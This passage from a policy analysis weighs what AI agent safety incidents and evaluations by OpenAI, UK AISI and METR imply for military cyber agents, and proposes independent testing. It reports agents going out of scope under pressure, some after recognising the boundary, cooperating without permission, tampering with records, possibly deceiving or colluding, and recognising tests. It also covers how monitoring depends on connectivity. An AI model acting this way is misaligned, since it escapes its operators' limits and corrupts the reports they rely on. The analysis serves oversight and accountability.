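The risk may also rise during a mission. OpenAI found that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on tasks that seemed impossible. A rate measured over the first hour may therefore understate the rate on the tenth day, when State A's agent would be most likely to have run out of permitted options.

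### How far the evidence applies to military systems

The percentages from these tests do not predict error rates for a military agent, because researchers chose tasks that would tempt the models, sometimes made success impossible, and removed protections that the public versions have. A careful armed force could give its agents solvable tasks, reward them for reporting failure, and use a separate program to block access to unapproved machines. It might then see far fewer violations than UK AISI did.

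Some of the test conditions are nevertheless closer to military use than to ordinary commercial use. An armed force would have to remove filters that stop a model from hacking, just as the testers did. Its agents would pursue difficult goals for long periods against defenders trying to block them. The monitoring that OpenAI now relies on needs a working connection, whereas the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to send little back. The worst attempt in the UK AISI incident failed because a member of the public was paying attention, and a commander could not count on that in an enemy network.

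The kinds of failure seen in these cases generalise better to other agents than the failure rates do. Models from two competing companies went out of scope under pressure, some after recognising the boundary. Agents also cooperated without permission and tampered with records. These results do not establish that a particular military agent would do the same, but its developers should have to show that it would not. A ministry would not show this by reporting only that its agent had passed its tests, particularly if it did not say how many trials it had run or whether the agent had recognised them as tests.

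Outsiders have no comparable way to check a military system. Even METR's unusually open investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company could remove confidential information from the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, though METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report was posted, considered the terms far too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

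The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for deeper inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training had caused the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. After an attack on the clinic, State B would have only the traces in its own network, while State A would hold the model, the training history and the test results.

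A state could narrow this gap without revealing its targets by letting independent evaluators with security clearance test its agents and publish the number of trials, the number of out-of-scope attempts and the proportion of stop orders obeyed. UK AISI set a useful example when it published its own failure and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests, and it was resuming most of them (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A defence ministry would find such openness harder, because an enemy could learn from the results. Without such openness, other states have no good reason to accept the ministry's assurance that its agents stay within their limits.
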